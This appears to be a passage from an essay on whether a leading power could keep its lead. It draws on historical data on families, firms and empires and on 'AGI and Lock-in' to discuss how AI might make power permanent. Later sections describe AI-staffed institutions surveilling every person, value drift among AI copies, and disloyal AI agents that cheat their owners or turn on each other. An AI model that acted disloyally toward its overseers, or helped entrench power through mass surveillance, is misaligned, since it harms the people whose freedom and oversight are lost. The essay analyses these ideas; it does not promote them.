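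Other leaders have taken on more than they could pay for. The historian Paul Kennedy argued in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) that leading states acquire military commitments that later outgrow their economies. Philip II of Spain, for example, stopped payments on his debts four times. The pattern is easier to see afterward than in advance. Kennedy worried about the United States, but the Soviet Union collapsed four years after his book was published.

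Even a leader who avoids all this eventually dies, and the next generation may want something else. The Ford family gave much of its wealth to the Ford Foundation. In 1976 Henry Ford's grandson resigned from the board, complaining that the foundation showed little sympathy for the capitalism that had paid for it.

Wages have had a similar but weaker effect. Christiano points out that someone who owns 1 percent of the world's capital and doesn't work receives only about 0.3 percent of the world's income, because most income goes to workers. If everyone saved the same fraction of their income and the economy grew 3 percent a year, that person's share of capital would halve about every 33 years. Rich people usually save a larger fraction of their income than others, which slows the decline, while taxes speed it up.

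### Families, companies and empires

Some advantages last for centuries. In 1427 the city of Florence surveyed the property and occupations of its households for a new tax. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, matched the surnames in that survey with those of Florentine taxpayers in 2011. They found that people whose namesakes had earned twice as much in 1427 earned about 3 percent more in 2011 (an elasticity of about 0.04).

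Having ancestors at the 90th percentile of earnings instead of the 10th was associated with 5 percent higher earnings in 2011. For wealth, the same difference in ancestors' rank was associated with 12 percent more real estate. Descendants were also more likely to work in certain elite occupations if their ancestors had. A shared surname doesn't prove descent, but the estimates were, if anything, slightly larger for rare surnames, which are more reliable evidence of it.

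These results concern wealth and status, but control over Florence changed hands much sooner. Palla Strozzi was the richest man in the 1427 survey, and seven years later the Medici family drove him into exile for the rest of his life. The Medici then dominated the city, with interruptions, until their last grand duke died without children in 1737.

The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks families rise and fall far more slowly than most studies suggest. Comparisons of parents' and children's incomes usually find that less than half of an advantage passes to the next generation. In *The Son Also Rises* (2014), which follows rare surnames in countries as different as Sweden and China, Clark estimates that 70 to 80 percent of an advantage in social status is passed on. He argues that income is a noisy measure of a family's status. For example, a banker's daughter who becomes a poorly paid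 professor hasn't lost much status. Averaging over everyone with the same surname removes this kind of noise.

Raj Chetty and colleagues object that distinctive surnames often belong to particular ethnic groups. Clark may therefore be measuring how slowly groups converge, which is weaker evidence about individual families. Barone and Mocetti also cite two studies that tested some of Clark's predictions and found no support for them.

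Even Clark's rate would leave only about 0.3 percent of an advantage after the 20 or so generations since 1427. The Florentine estimate of 4 percent implies that families kept about 85 percent of their advantage each generation. Barone and Mocetti explain part of this by showing that social mobility was much lower in the 15th century than it is now. Persistence can also be much higher at the very top of the income distribution. They cite a Swedish study that found an income elasticity of about 0.9 for this group, although Sweden has high mobility overall.

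The richest individuals hold their places for a much shorter time. Robert Arnott, William Bernstein and Lillian Wu found that fewer than one in ten of the 400 people on *Forbes* magazine's first list of the richest Americans, from 1982, were on the 2014 list. Many had died and left their money to several heirs. Others were still very rich, but their fortunes had grown more slowly than those of the newcomers.

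Large companies don't last much better. Only about 50 of the 500 companies on *Fortune*'s first list of the largest American industrial firms, from 1955, were still on it in 2019. This figure exaggerates how much control the others lost, because *Fortune* later let service companies onto the list and because companies also disappear from it when they merge. Mobil dropped out after it merged with Exxon in 1999. Both companies were pieces of Standard Oil, which the US government had broken into 34 parts in 1911. Its founder, John D. Rockefeller, became even richer after the breakup but had less control over the oil industry.

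States have held power for longer. Samuel Arbesman studied 41 ancient empires and found that they lasted about 220 years on average, and that old empires were no more likely to fall in a given year than young ones. The political scientist George Modelski counts Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain (twice) and the United States as leaders of world politics since about 1500, with each period of leadership lasting roughly a century. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and none of these leaders controlled most of the world.

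We can compare these figures with the leader's 35-year doubling time by converting them to half-lives, assuming a constant rate of loss and 30 years per generation.

| Case | What the leader has | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Richest Americans, 1982–2014 | Wealth | about 9 years |
| Largest American companies, 1955–2019 | Sales | about 20 years |
| Families in Clark's studies | Status | about 70 years |
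| Florentine families, 1427–2011 | Earnings | about 125 years |
| Ancient empires | Control | about 150 years |

The comparison is rough because the figures for families measure how much of an average advantage remains, while the others count how many leaders remain. Still, a state seems much more likely than a company to stay on top long enough for its advantage to compound.

The empires' leads were limited by the loss of their growth advantage as well as by collapse. An empire that grew 2 percent a year faster than its rivals for 220 years would end up about 80 times as large, relative to them, as when it started. Few empires came close to this, so their advantage must usually have faded long before they fell.

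### How AI could stop the losses

Christiano expects machine intelligence to reverse most of these losses. Owners would receive the income that now goes to workers. They could also build machines that share their values, and these machines could manage a fortune indefinitely. He thinks redistribution might also stop being a threat, because machines might gain political rights and vote for those values. This last claim is doubtful, because people who lost their wages but kept their votes would have more reason than they do now to tax the owners of machines.

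For a long time, nobody had worked out in detail how such stability would function. Holden Karnofsky relied on the idea in a series of essays, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) he listed it among the series' weakest points and called his own treatment "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman supply much of the missing detail in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, though they don't claim that anyone will build such an institution.

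*What is lock-in* reports that Finnveden uses *lock-in* to mean that some feature of the world will very probably last for a very long time. The distribution of power could be such a feature.

The first step is to store the goals. A written constitution doesn't cover cases its drafters never considered, but an institution could store an entire artificial mind and restart it centuries later to ask how the goals apply to a new case. Error-correcting codes would protect each copy from small faults, and storing copies in many places would keep any local disaster from destroying them all.

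The harder problem is *value drift*, a gradual change in what an actor wants. An AI system has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its goals. An institution could reduce this risk by often resetting its systems to a tested state, having fresh copies supervise experienced ones, and letting several copies vote on important decisions.

If each copy has a 1 percent chance of misjudging a case and the errors are independent, a majority of five copies will be wrong only about once in 100,000 cases. But if the same misleading argument fools every copy, the vote will be wrong as often as a single copy would. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving the copies the evidence in different orders and having less informed copies check the conclusions of better informed ones. As a last resort, the institution could forbid research into dangerous ideas or stop technological progress.

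An institution staffed by AI systems wouldn't need the cooperation of human soldiers or officials, and it could watch anyone who might rebel. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, assigning one AI system to watch each person on Earth around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. If computation became a thousand times cheaper, this surveillance would cost less than 1 percent of today's world output.

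It's less clear how much a leader would gain by not dying. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that dictators would stay in power only about four years longer on average if they didn't age. Most of the other threats to a dictator come from people, so loyal AI systems might help him more than a longer life would.

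### Where the argument depends on having already won

All of this requires a solution to AI alignment, which nobody has yet. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution that already dominates the world would face an easier version of the problem, because it could use systems no more capable than people, check them with slow, expensive methods, and stop anyone else from building better ones.

A leader that is only slightly ahead can't do any of these things safely. If it grows 2 percentage points a year faster than its rival, and checking its AI systems slows its growth by 2 points, it no longer grows faster. If it freezes its technology to prevent drift, the rival overtakes it. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore gives good reasons to think that a winner could keep its power, but much weaker reasons to think that a small lead would last long enough to produce one.

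Hanson is less worried about disloyal AI systems. He has argued that economists' models of how agents cheat their employers don't generally show larger losses when the agents are smarter. That is somewhat reassuring while courts can enforce contracts and owners can switch to another system, but much less so if the agent runs the army, because most of these models assume institutions strong enough to punish the agent.

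Copies could also turn against each other. If someone filled an institution with copies of a human brain, each copy would care about its own happiness and career, and they might fight like Möngke's brothers. Finnveden and colleagues expect newly designed AI systems to avoid this more easily, because their designers could give them all the same impersonal goal.

According to *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, it is easier to build AI systems and institutions to pursue goals that are easy to check. A ruler who wants the largest possible navy can count the ships, but one who wants a just society can't easily tell whether the AI is providing it. The second ruler may have to accept more drift from the goal or settle for a cruder one.

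A loyal AI system doesn't protect its owner from their own mistakes, either. In the discussion of *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Wei Dai argued that an AI that defers to its user will also defer to the user's errors, which rivals can exploit. Christiano replied that the owner could give very broad instructions, such as to make money and keep the owner in control of it, and leave the AI to choose the business. This helps with investments, but an owner who misunderstands what control requires could still give control away.

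In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that power and values could also become permanent if people stop aging, or if distant star systems turn out to be easier to defend than to conquer. Both would again help a leader most after it had become dominant.

AI might also make the years before that more dangerous. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AI systems could speed up the social and technological changes that cause wars and shifts of power, so that a single year contains a great deal of turmoil. If everything happened 100 times as fast, the average empire would last about two years. A leader's relative size would also double in about four months instead of 35 years, so it would still double about six times before it fell. Faster growth therefore helps a leader stay ahead of its internal problems only if those problems speed up less than its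 growth does.

A leader could first make its institutions stable for a few decades, then use that time to make them stable for centuries. Partners who distrust each other could jointly design an AI system to enforce a compromise, which might prevent the kind of split that divided Charlemagne's empire. They would have to agree on the compromise while each still had the power to leave.
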